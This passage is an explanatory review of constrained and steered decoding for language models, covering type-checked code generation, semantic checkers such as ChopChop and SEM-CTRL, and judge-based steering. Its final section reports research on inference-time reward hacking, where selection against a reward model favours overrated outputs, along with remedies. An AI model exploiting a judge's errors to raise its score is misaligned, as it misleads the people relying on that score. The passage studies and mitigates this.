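A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. In an example from Huang and colleagues, CodeT5 had to write Java code that returns the first odd number in a list. Without a type constraint, its code returned an undeclared variable. The constraint blocked that error, but the code then returned a well-typed expression that was still wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that CodeT5 gave the correct expression a low probability because it hadn't learned Java's rule for converting integers, which a type constraint can't teach it.

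### What happens when a checker rejects correct code

Biagiola and colleagues compare three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those the language permits, and those the checker accepts. They call the overlap between these sets "alignment". They argue that a constraint does harm when the model often writes valid programs that the checker rejects.

The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled. One rejected program, meant to count even and odd palindromes, called a function named `isPalindrome` that it defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker accepts only names that are already defined.

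With the constraint, the model could still write "is", because the built-in function `isNaN` also begins that way. It could not continue with "Palindrome", so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. It then defined a helper function called `isN` but never used it. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it reached a limit.

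As in the PyTorch example, the mask permitted the start of a name and later blocked the ending the model would otherwise have generated. But `isPalindrome` was a correct choice, whereas `matrix_rank`, the function blocked in the PyTorch example, really was unavailable. Lookahead, which neither study tried, could have made "is" less likely, and the model might then have written the palindrome test directly inside the loop. A checker that accepted `isPalindrome` would be better still.

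This kind of checker has difficulty with functions that are used before they are defined. When the model writes `isPalindrome(i)` first, the code so far doesn't show whether a definition will follow or what types it will have. Biagiola and colleagues argue that supporting this would require backtracking whenever a later definition didn't fit, which in the worst case would be no faster than rejection sampling.

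They also measured how unlikely each program was under the model, using the average negative log probability of its tokens. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less likely than free ones on 22% of tasks, averaged over models and benchmarks, and significantly more likely on 2%. At temperature 1, the figures were 16% and 1%. For Gemma 2 2B, the programs that ran into a limit were the least likely. On tasks where both methods gave a correct answer, there was no clear difference.

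This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a complete checker would also make programs less likely whenever it blocked a token the model preferred. The 982 rejected programs are stronger evidence because they show directly that the checker excluded valid code.

### Training the model to suit the checker

One remedy is to train the model to avoid what the checker doesn't support. Biagiola and colleagues chose tasks on which fewer than 10% of a model's solutions passed the checker, which made up about a quarter of each benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A solution scored 1 if it passed the checker and 0 if it didn't, whether or not it solved the task.

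The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests before and after training, at temperature 0.1.

| Model and benchmark | Constrained: before → after | Free: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0 → 32.1 | 35.7 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9 → 46.6 | 50.4 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3 → 77.6 | 82.3 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1 → 76.3 | 79.5 → 80.1 |

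As intended, the training raised the share of unconstrained HumanEval programs that passed the type checker from 72% to 92%, and far fewer constrained programs reached a limit. On each benchmark, Qwen2.5 32B regained more than half of the performance it had lost under the constraint. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the gap between constrained and unconstrained generation closed only because unconstrained generation got worse. The training probably caused this by rewarding well-typed programs that didn't solve the task.

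After training, constrained generation still didn't outperform free generation on any benchmark. The test tasks included the ones Biagiola and colleagues used for training, so the results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

### Making the checker complete

The other remedy is to extend the checker to accept everything the language permits. Biagiola and colleagues had no complete type checker for unfinished TypeScript, so they tested this idea on the syntax of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They wrote a complete grammar, then made four incomplete versions by forbidding features that are never strictly necessary. Three models each wrote 100 files ten times at temperature 0.1. The table shows the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference.

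| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Dotted names forbidden | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Only the space before "=" forbidden | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped Gemma, the smallest model, most. Gemma produced invalid files 41% of the time without the grammar, but more exact matches than Qwen2.5 32B did once the grammar was applied. Qwen2.5 32B gained one percentage point, and the 80-billion-parameter model gained nothing because it made almost no syntax errors.

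Forbidding a single space did far more damage than forbidding comments. The 80-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and 97% of its outputs hit the token or time limit. Biagiola and colleagues conclude that even spacing carries meaning for these models. A related explanation is that a restriction hurts most when it blocks something the model writes often. Models usually write `name = value`, so forbidding the space interferes with almost every line, whereas they may rarely add comments to such files. A developer can therefore estimate the risk by generating programs without the restriction and counting how many valid ones the checker rejects.

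The TOML results show that a complete checker can help and that small omissions in a checker can do a lot of harm. They don't show how much a complete type checker would help with TypeScript, where the errors are different and such a checker would be much harder to build.

### Letting the compiler explain the error

A type constraint blocks a token without giving the model a reason, and it can't change code the model has already written. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 type-constrained decoder, instead uses the ordinary compiler to check unfinished code. While the model writes, a program repeatedly takes the code so far, closes any open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and sends the result to the compiler. If the compiler finds an error that later code can't fix, generation stops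 and the model starts again with the error message in its prompt.

This checker is for Rust, a language with strict rules about how programs use memory. It accepts names that the code hasn't defined yet, so a call like `isPalindrome(i)` would not cause an early rejection. It is designed never to reject code that could still be completed, but it misses some code that can't be. This makes it unsuitable as a mask, but a missed error is less serious here because the compiler checks the finished file anyway. The checker caught half of the errors within three lines of where they occurred, but because it accepts undefined names, it often caught errors involving them much later.

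The method needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it works with commercial models. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on translating C libraries into Rust and on using recently changed libraries. They compared the method with the usual practice of compiling each finished file and returning any errors to the model, allowing both the same maximum number of attempts. The table gives averages over the seven models.

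| Method | Files that failed to compile | Passed tests: translation | Passed tests: changed libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 65.9% | 24.5% | 28.3% |
| Errors returned after each finished file | 20.7% | 49.8% | 69.3% |
| Errors also returned during writing | 13.1% | 52.4% | 73.6% |

Compile errors are still common when the language is strict and the task is large. Even with Opus 4.8, about half of first attempts failed to compile. Most of the improvement came from ordinary compiler feedback, and checking during generation added a few percentage points. It also cut the average extra time over a single attempt from 233 seconds to 135, because the model spent less time finishing files that could no longer compile.

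Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues could not compare this with type-constrained decoding because they knew of no such decoder for Rust. For TypeScript, the evidence favours letting the model write freely and compiling the result. If the program fails, a developer can return the error message to the model, have it try again under a constraint, or do both. The 2025 repair experiments did both, which produced more correct programs than returning the error message alone, although the constrained retry again had the advantage of an extra attempt.

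## How far can exact rules of meaning be enforced during generation?

Type checking is only one exact rule of meaning. A developer may also want a rewritten program to compute the same result as the original, a script never to crash, or a robot's plan to contain only actions the robot can carry out. An output either satisfies such a rule or doesn't, whereas judging politeness requires a learned model. To enforce one of these rules while a model writes, a program must determine whether the current prefix can still lead to a valid output, even though the prefix can have infinitely many continuations.

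Early systems solved this for one kind of language at a time. PICARD (Scholak et al., 2021) combined a grammar with extra checks written specifically for SQL. Synchromesh (Poesia et al., 2022) used a completion engine, which takes an unfinished program and returns the tokens that may come next. According to Li and colleagues at Netflix, Synchromesh handled only fairly simple languages and had to recheck the whole program after every token.

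### From a prefix to a set of programs

Programmers usually define rules of meaning on a program's syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together, rather than on its characters. ChopChop, the system by Nagy and colleagues, therefore converts the prefix into the set of syntax trees that its continuations could produce. It removes the trees that break the rule and checks whether any are left.

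In ChopChop's example, the output must be a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2". If it writes "+" next, the 2 is complete and the sum contains an even number whatever follows, so ChopChop rejects the token. If it writes another 2, the sum can still become "1+221", which is valid, so ChopChop accepts the token.

The check has three steps:

1. ChopChop builds the set of possible trees. The 2 may be a complete number or the start of a longer one, and more numbers may follow. The set is infinite, but a short definition that refers to itself can describe it: a sum is either a number or a smaller sum plus a number.
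2. Functions called pruners cut the set down. The user writes one for each rule. In the example, one pruner keeps only numbers that end in an odd digit. The other keeps only even totals, using the fact that a total is even if its two parts are both even or both odd.
3. ChopChop checks whether the remaining set is empty. It first assumes that every part of the definition is empty, then marks a part as non-empty when it finds an example, and repeats this until nothing changes. The definition has finitely many parts, so the process ends.

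Nagy and colleagues prove two theorems about this kind of generation. The soundness theorem guarantees that every program returned satisfies the rule as long as the test of the finished program is reliable, even if the prefix check is too lenient.

By the completeness theorem, if a check never rejects a prefix that can still be completed into a valid program, adding it to top-k or top-p sampling leaves every valid program at least as likely as before. Every prefix of a valid program can be completed, so the check never interrupts an unconstrained run that would have produced one.

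Neither theorem guarantees that generation will finish, and ChopChop skews the relative probabilities of valid programs in the same way as masking.

### Rewriting code without changing its result

ChopChop's main application is refactoring, or rewriting code without changing what it computes. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so ChopChop enforces a narrower rule. The user lists permitted rewrites, such as changing x + y to y + x, and a program applies them repeatedly to the original code, up to a fixed limit. It stores the results in an e-graph, a data structure that can hold a huge number of equivalent expressions by storing their shared parts only once.

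The model can then write only expressions from the e-graph, but it may name parts of them. For example, in a formula for the distance between two points, it could define dx as x2 − x1. Once the definition is complete, ChopChop adds a rewrite that lets dx replace x2 − x1 in the rest of the formula.

Nagy and colleagues tested this on ten tasks in a small language, using three code models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They ran each model on each task at five temperatures, which gave 150 attempts per method. The table shows how many attempts produced an equivalent program.

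| Prompt | No constraint | Grammar only | Equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for code only | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| Also asks for markers around the code | 26 | 39 | 124 |

The models did badly without the equivalence check partly because they added explanations, which the grammar didn't prevent. In this language, a function call is a name followed by its arguments, so the grammar accepted a sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version" as a series of function calls. The equivalence check rejects such a sentence because its words aren't variables in the original program.

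The test counted any equivalent program as correct, whether or not the refactoring improved the code, so a model could have scored 100% by copying its input.

Nagy and colleagues also used ChopChop to build a type checker for a small part of TypeScript. It raised the number of programs that compiled from 781 to 932 out of 1,080. The dedicated type checker from 2025, which covers more of the language, reached 1,035. When only the grammar of ChopChop's part of TypeScript was enforced, the number fell to 651, probably because the grammar blocked valid code outside that part.

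The checks are slow. The largest model, CodeLlama 13B, took about 81 milliseconds per token on its own, and ChopChop added 49 to 173 milliseconds, depending on the task and temperature.

A model can also get stuck when a valid continuation exists. In one program generated with only a grammar constraint, CodeLlama 7B declared a value as constant and later tried to reduce it in a loop. ChopChop's type rule would allow the declaration but block the change. Nagy and colleagues report that models typically can't recover from such a conflict. At best they add filler such as blank space or comments, and at worst they write arithmetic so deeply nested that the checker times out.

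### Scripts that cannot crash

Code that passes a type checker can still fail while running or never stop. No algorithm can determine for every program in an ordinary programming language whether it will stop. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the language so that every program in it stops. Their video game generates new abilities for the player's character as short scripts and runs them immediately, with no programmer to correct mistakes.

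The scripts are in sLua, a simplified version of the language Lua. Functions can't call themselves, loops have a limited number of repetitions, and lists can't grow. Scripts interact with the game through a fixed set of 55 functions, which Li and colleagues designed so that a script never has to handle a missing object. The game also limits how many times one effect can trigger another in a chain. Li and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every script their method completes runs to the end without an error.

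During generation, a set of small parsers tracks the script, each handling one kind of construct. The program fills in each parser's grammar with the names and types available at that point. For example, only a boolean expression can follow `local b: boolean =`, so the grammar includes only variables and functions that can lead to one. sLua puts the type before the value, so the parser has few possibilities to track. The model can still write any correct sLua program.

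Li and colleagues tested the method with eight descriptions of ability sets, such as magic that combines ice and poison, and ran each one ten times. Each set consisted of four abilities and up to four effects. The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 Coder succeeded more often with the constraint than without it, and more often than unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The constrained model failed only when the constraint pushed it into endless repetition and the program stopped it after 1,500 tokens. The proof covers only completed scripts, so a game would need a fallback for when generation fails.

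A script that never crashes can still be a poor ability or fail to match its description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the results for code quality and how well they matched their descriptions. When every method could retry after an error, 33 of the 80 constrained results scored at least 90 out of 100, compared with 38 of Claude's own. Claude may have rated its own results more favourably, so this comparison is weak evidence.

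In a speed test on one ability set, constrained generation produced 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 without the constraint. This excludes the time spent updating the parsers.

### Using a solver to reason about values

Restricting the language isn't an option for someone who needs ordinary C code. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, instead check C programs for three specific errors: using a null pointer, dividing by zero, and reading a variable before it has a value. (A pointer holds the location of something in memory, and a null pointer leads nowhere.)

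Their example is a function that takes a whole number `num` and contains these two statements:

`int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

The first requests memory for a number, and the second stores 16 divided by `num` there. The types are correct, but the function can fail if the memory request returns a null pointer or if `num` is zero. No later code can repair either fault. The checker should therefore allow the division only where the preceding code ensures that `num` isn't zero, for example inside an `if` that tests for this.

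Exact rules of meaning depend on the values that variables can take. Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop's sets of trees are poorly suited to enforcing them, because the sets would need a separate symbol for every combination of values, and a single 32-bit integer can take more than four billion values.

AGDecode represents the unfinished program as a syntax tree with holes where code is missing. It attaches information to the tree, such as which variables exist and what their types are, and translates the rules into logical formulas. A separate program called a solver then determines whether the holes can be filled to satisfy the formulas.

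Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the solver always finds the answer, but real solvers sometimes don't. When the solver fails, AGDecode can reject the token, which is safe but may block good code, as the incomplete TypeScript checker did. It can also let the model continue and check again once more of the program is written, but it may then have to discard what the model wrote in the meantime. Maghera and colleagues describe the extra computation as modest when the checks run at regular boundaries in the program.

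### Valid plans that miss the goal

A program that never divides by zero can still give the wrong answer. In *SEM-CTRL*, Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2025) distinguish valid outputs, which follow the rules, from correct outputs, which also solve the task. Their method uses exact rules to guarantee validity and searches for a correct answer.

The main test is Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges coloured blocks. In slides for the paper's 2026 journal publication, Albinhassan and colleagues start with a red, a green and a blue block on a table. The goal is a tower with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and red on top.

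| Plan | Valid? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up red, pick up green, stack blue on green | no, the hand can hold only one block | no |
| Pick up blue, stack it on red, pick up green, stack it on blue | yes | no, wrong tower |
| Pick up blue, stack it on green, pick up red, stack it on blue | yes | yes |

SEM-CTRL expresses the rules in an answer set grammar, which adds logical conditions and background facts to an ordinary grammar. For example, a context-free grammar can require some a's followed by some b's and some c's, but it takes a further condition, which an answer set grammar can include, to require equal numbers of each. In Blocksworld, the conditions allow a block to be picked up only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. A solver applies the conditions at every generation step, which left between 1 and 15 permitted tokens in the experiments.

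To find a correct plan, SEM-CTRL uses Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a tree of the beginnings it has tried. In each round, it follows a promising branch, adds the permitted next tokens, and has the model complete the plan under the mask. It then scores the plan by how close it comes to the goal and updates the average score of every branch it passed through. After a prefix s, it follows the token a with the highest value of

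Q(s, a) + β × q(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average score of the plans tried through token a, and q(a | s) is the token's probability under the mask. N(s) is the number of visits to all tokens after s, N(s, a) is the number of visits to a, and β sets how much the search explores. The second term is largest for tokens that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried.

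Albinhassan and colleagues tested the rules and the search separately on 50 Blocksworld problems, using Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | 1B, no rules | 1B, all rules | 70B, no rules | 70B, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy plan | 0 | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Best of many sampled plans | 6 | 56 | 66 | 90 |
| Tree search | 12 | 76 | 46 | 98 |

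With all the rules enforced, every plan was valid, but the small model's single greedy plan was correct only 6% of the time. Searching without the rules didn't help it much either. Combining search with the rules worked far better, because the search no longer tried impossible plans. Sampling many valid plans and keeping the best one gave much of the same benefit, but the tree search needed fewer attempts. With the larger model, it tried about 19 plans per problem, compared with 50 for sampling. A grammar that enforced only the form of a plan made no difference except in the tree search.

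On the full set of 600 problems, SEM-CTRL solved 74.0% with the small model and 96.8% with the large one. Three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, scored 94.5% (o1-preview), 96.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 98.5% (o4-mini). The differences between the large Llama model and both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not statistically significant.

SEM-CTRL solved every puzzle in six sets of smaller ones, including Sudoku and colouring the points of a graph, even with the small model. The reasoning models solved only 75% of the graph problems, but the reported averages imply that there were just eight such problems.

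These comparisons give SEM-CTRL an advantage. The reasoning models had the rules only in their prompt, whereas SEM-CTRL could try up to 200 plans per Blocksworld problem and had a hand-written score that showed when it had succeeded. Part of that score came from Pyperplan, a planning program that doesn't use a language model. A developer who can write exact rules and a test for the goal could often give the whole problem to such a planner instead. The reasoning models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

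With the large Llama model, SEM-CTRL generated 589 tokens per Blocksworld problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini. But checking the rules added about 36 seconds per problem, and about 123 seconds for puzzles about letter patterns, which had much deeper parse trees. In the worst case, checking time grows exponentially.

Whoever writes the rules also decides which requirements count as validity and which as correctness. Albinhassan and colleagues could have required valid plans to reach the goal, but they wanted general rules that would work for any Blocksworld problem. As a compromise, their sample grammar permits the word "end" only when the blocks have reached the goal, but a plan can also stop without that word.

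Some tasks, such as extracting information as JSON, have no usable score for correctness. For that task, Albinhassan and colleagues turned off the search and enforced only the grammar. The output was always valid, as with XGrammar.

### Writing the rules

All of these methods need someone to write the rules precisely. ChopChop's users must supply a grammar and write pruners that work on infinite sets, and a badly written pruner may never finish. SEM-CTRL's users need to know answer set programming, a specialised logic language. Albinhassan and colleagues acknowledge that this may discourage people from using SEM-CTRL, but cite recent work in which language models write such rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

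Mistakes in the rules would undermine the guarantee, no matter who wrote the rules. If the Blocksworld grammar left out the condition that a block must have nothing on top of it when it is moved, SEM-CTRL would accept a plan that pulls a block from under another.

Rules can also be too strict. ChopChop rejects a correct refactoring if the listed rewrites can't produce it. Nagy and colleagues searched by hand for such cases among 600 programs that models had written without the equivalence check. They found eight that one could consider equivalent but that the rewrites couldn't prove equivalent. These were short arithmetic expressions, and listing enough rewrites for a full programming language would be much harder.

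## How can a quality that only a learned judge recognises be enforced?

Nobody can write exact rules for whether a text is polite, toxic or on topic, so a system that must control these qualities relies on a learned judge. The judge is usually a neural network trained on texts that people have labelled, and it outputs a score, such as a 97% probability that a text is toxic.

### Why masking doesn't work

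A mask removes a token only if no acceptable continuation remains. When the requirement is tone, an acceptable continuation nearly always remains. For example, "The first draft was terrible" could still become "The first draft was terrible, but this one is excellent". A mask would therefore keep almost every token, and the model could still finish with an insult. A list of banned words doesn't solve this, because it misses insults made of ordinary words and blocks harmless uses of the listed ones.

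Neural judges also lack the structure that makes exact checks fast. A parser updates its state after each token, but Ahmed and colleagues know of no efficient way to update a neural judge's score from the new token alone. No known algorithm can efficiently convert every neural judge into a compact description of the texts it accepts, as an automaton describes every working day of 2026, because this conversion is NP-hard even for a single artificial neuron.

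### Weighting tokens by the expected score

Lookahead still works if it uses an expected score instead of future validity. Let J(w) be the judge's score for a complete text w, from 0 to 1, and let Φ(x) now be the average of J(w) over the texts the model would write if it continued freely from prefix x. As before, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate token t by Φ(xt) and rescales the results.

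Suppose a model is giving feedback on an essay, and the judge scores how polite the feedback is. The model has written "Your essay is" and has three possible next words.

| Next word | Model's probability | Expected politeness | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| interesting | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.675 |
| not | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.250 |

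"Not" remains fairly likely because it could lead to "not bad" as well as "not worth reading". "Terrible" becomes unlikely but not impossible.

Computing Φ exactly would require the judge to score every possible continuation, so methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier on prefixes of labelled texts. Each prefix gets the label of its full text, such as formal or informal, so the classifier learns to predict from a prefix how likely the finished text is to be formal. During generation, this prediction replaces Φ.

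FUDGE needs labelled texts for every quality, and its classifier learns how those texts ended, which may differ from how the language model would continue them. Cheng and Amo Alonso note in *LiSeCo* (2024) that consulting an outside evaluator while the model writes can also slow generation.

Tu and colleagues (2024) use the language model as the judge and call the result an estimate of future constraint satisfaction. The program adds a statement of the constraint to the unfinished text and measures the probability the model gives that statement. This avoids training a separate classifier, but the estimate is only as good as the model's ability to recognise the quality, and it may depend on how the developer words the statement.

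### Spreading one judgement over many continuations

SConE, Ahmed and colleagues' method, uses an existing judge without further training. It drafts one continuation for each candidate token, then uses the judge's gradient, which indicates how the score would change if the input changed slightly, to estimate the scores of similar texts. Scoring many trial continuations for every candidate would be slow, and if the quality is rare, most of them would lack it.

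1. The program keeps only the most probable next tokens. For each one, a small model called ModernBERT drafts the rest of the text. ModernBERT fills in blanks, so it is faster than having the main model write the draft one token at a time.
2. At each position in the draft, the program computes the probability of every alternative token, given the rest of the draft. It treats the positions as independent of each other, which defines a simple distribution over similar texts.
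3. The judge represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Because the positions are independent, the program can compute the average embedding of all the similar texts directly, without generating them.
4. The judge scores the draft once and supplies its gradient. The program then estimates the average score as

Φ ≈ J(draft) + gradient · (average embedding − draft's embedding).

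For example, if the draft scores 0.7 and the difference between the average embedding and the draft's should lower the score by 0.1, the estimate is 0.6. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the embedding, so it is less reliable for texts that differ more from the draft.

### How well SConE satisfies its judge

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on three tasks. In the toxicity task, the 1-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 continued 400 passages from a standard collection, half of them toxic, with up to 25 tokens. In the sentiment task, a version of the older model GPT-2 trained on film reviews had to write positive reviews from 600 short openings. In the topic task, Llama 3.2 continued 300 openings on six subjects.

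They compared SConE with ordinary random sampling, beam search and best-of-N. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Best-of-N generates N complete texts and returns the one the judge scores highest.

Each cell below gives the result, then the perplexity. The result is the percentage of passages for which at least one of ten continuations was toxic in the toxicity column, and the judge's average score out of 100 in the others. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case Llama 3 70B, and researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent text.

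| Method | Toxicity (lower is better) | Positive sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 37.25 / 12.2 | 57.1 / 21.2 | 91.9 / 6.2 |
| Beam search | 17.25 / 8.0 | 58.8 / 4.0 | 91.6 / 3.8 |
| Best-of-N | 2.75 / 15.5 | 60.7 / 10.8 | 97.5 / 8.4 |
| SConE | 0.25 / 14.9 | 93.1 / 21.0 | 99.1 / 7.4 |

SConE had the best score on every task. Its lead was small for topic, where the openings already kept most texts on the subject. For sentiment, the size of its lead over best-of-N is unclear because the paper gives two figures for best-of-N. Ahmed and colleagues averaged the lowest of the ten scores for each opening. On this measure, SConE got 84.5, while best-of-N got 15.2 in their table but 70.8 in their text.

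Ahmed and colleagues summarise these results by saying that their method satisfies the constraint with a probability above 95% without reducing quality. That fits the toxicity and topic results, but the average sentiment score was slightly lower, at 93.1. Perplexity rose somewhat in the toxicity and topic tasks. It nearly doubled, to 23.9, when they steered the model towards toxic text instead of away from it. In that test, 93.75% of passages had at least one toxic continuation, compared with 62.5% for best-of-N.

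A bigger problem is that the same judge both steered the model and measured its success. Ahmed and colleagues treat this judge as the ground truth, so the results measure how well SConE raises the judge's score, not whether a person would find the text less toxic.

Some independent evidence supports the toxicity judge. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) compares several ways of making models less toxic, using what appears to be the same classifier. Across models and methods, the classifier's average scores correlated at 0.96 with those of a much larger language model, which mostly agreed with human raters on a sample of 200 texts. But none of the methods used the classifier to steer the output. It could be accurate on ordinary text and still misjudge text that a program selected because the classifier scored it highly.

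Perplexity is a weak measure of quality. In the same study, it had a correlation of zero with fluency as scored by the larger model. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. One steered model produced "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Ahmed and colleagues also attribute beam search's low perplexity in the toxicity task to repetition. Good descriptive writing can have high perplexity.

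### Moving the model's hidden states

Cheng and Amo Alonso's LiSeCo changes the model's internal calculations instead of its token probabilities. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A simple classifier called a linear probe can often detect qualities such as tone from these numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 1.

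To train the toxicity probes, Cheng and Amo Alonso ran about 24,000 online comments through a model and recorded its hidden states. An existing toxicity classifier scored each comment, and each layer's probe learned to predict that score. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate on comments they hadn't seen. Accuracy was about 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for distinguishing English from Spanish.

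The developer then chooses a range of acceptable scores, for example a toxicity between 0 and 0.005. While the model writes, the program checks the hidden state after each layer from about the ninth onwards. If the score is in the range, the program does nothing. Otherwise, it moves the hidden state by the shortest distance that brings the score to the edge of the range. If x is the hidden state, W the probe's weights and b the weighted sum at the edge, the new state is

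x′ = x + (b − W · x) / |W|² × W.

Because W · W equals |W|², the new weighted sum is W · x + (b − W · x) = b, as required. For example, if x = (2, 1), W = (3, 4) and b = 0, then W · x is 10 and |W|² is 25, so the program adds −10/25 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). The new state is (0.8, −0.6), and its weighted sum is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. This small calculation adds almost nothing to the running time.

This guarantees that the probe's score is within the chosen range at every layer where the program intervenes, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the guarantee would extend to the classifier's score for the output if the probe predicted that score correctly for every possible hidden state, which they acknowledge is rarely true in practice. Even with such a probe, the guarantee would cover only the classifier's score, and a reader might judge the text differently.

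The tests of LiSeCo used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. Lowering the permitted score consistently reduced the share of texts that the classifier labelled toxic or negative. But some toxic and negative texts remained even at the most extreme settings, where the probes' scores were close to zero. LiSeCo was competitive with other methods that change hidden states, and it usually kept perplexity close to that of the unsteered model. Again, the classifier that measured the results had also supplied the training scores.

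The language task shows how a probe can accept text that fails the task. LiSeCo steered the models from English to Spanish, and a separate language classifier estimated the probability that each output was Spanish. For Gemma, that probability averaged 91% on prompts like the training data but only 29% on prompts containing computer code. Gemma often wrote in other Romance languages, such as French or Portuguese. A likely reason is that the probe had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish, so it could accept French because it wasn't English.

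LiSeCo may also be less useful for chatbots than these results suggest. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested it on base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Macocco and colleagues tested three related methods on both kinds of model. On models trained to follow instructions, these methods had almost no effect when used to add a topic, though they usually reduced toxicity at least a little. On base models, they could add a topic, but the text became less fluent and followed the prompt less well. Prompting and further training were better at adding topics but worse at reducing toxicity.

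### When the judge's errors take over

All these methods favour text that the judge or probe scores highly, including text that gets a high score by mistake. Such mistakes are more likely when the input is unlike the judge's training data or someone has worded it to fool the judge, but steering can also produce overrated text when neither is the case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring text is often one that the judge overrated, just as the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most.

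A hypothetical case shows why quality can rise and then fall as N grows. Suppose that 10% of a model's texts are good, 89% are poor, and 1% are poor texts that the judge mistakenly scores above all others. Best-of-N returns a good text if the N samples include at least one good text and no overrated one. The probability of this is 0.99ᴺ − 0.89ᴺ.

| Texts generated (N) | Returns a good text | Returns an overrated text |
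|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 59% | 10% |
| 20 | 72% | 18% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |

The judge's average score rises with every increase in N, so a developer who looked only at this score would choose 300.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and a wider group of similar methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. They describe a rise followed by a fall as inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on how the judge's errors relate to its scores.

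In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the gap using ARGS, a method that adjusts each token's probability with a reward model. A reward model is a judge trained to predict which answers people prefer. In effect, ARGS multiplies a token's probability by exp(steering strength × reward). The reward model scores the unfinished text as if it were complete, so it can misjudge a good beginning.

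The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 1,000 prompts at four steering strengths from 0.5 to 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the steered answers with unsteered ones. As the strength increased, the reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 came to prefer the unsteered answer more than 60% of the time. There was no sign of this problem at a strength of 0.5.

GPT-4 is also a learned judge and can make mistakes, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. But ARGS did not use GPT-4 for steering, so it could not exploit GPT-4's errors unless the reward model shared them.

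Weak steering avoids this problem but may not do enough. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. If the neutral response has a reward of 2, the left-leaning one a reward of 1, and the steering strength is 1, the steered model gives the neutral response only 23% of the time. Increasing the difference in rewards from 1 to 3 raises this to 69%. But a larger difference also gives a real judge's errors more influence.

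One remedy is to cap the reward any single token can receive. When Wang and colleagues set the cap at 2, the reward model scored the answers lower, but GPT-4's ratings no longer fell as the steering became stronger. A cap of 5 helped less, though it was still better than no cap at the higher strengths.

Another remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks at random among the candidates but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance, so a single overrated text no longer wins every time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that this works well for language models when its settings are properly tuned, but *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit for models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type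 of judging error.

Khalaf and colleagues also offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the steering strength at which true quality peaks. It requires a sample of texts with both the judge's scores and true quality ratings, so a developer who uses it must still have people, or at least a more reliable judge, rate some of the output.

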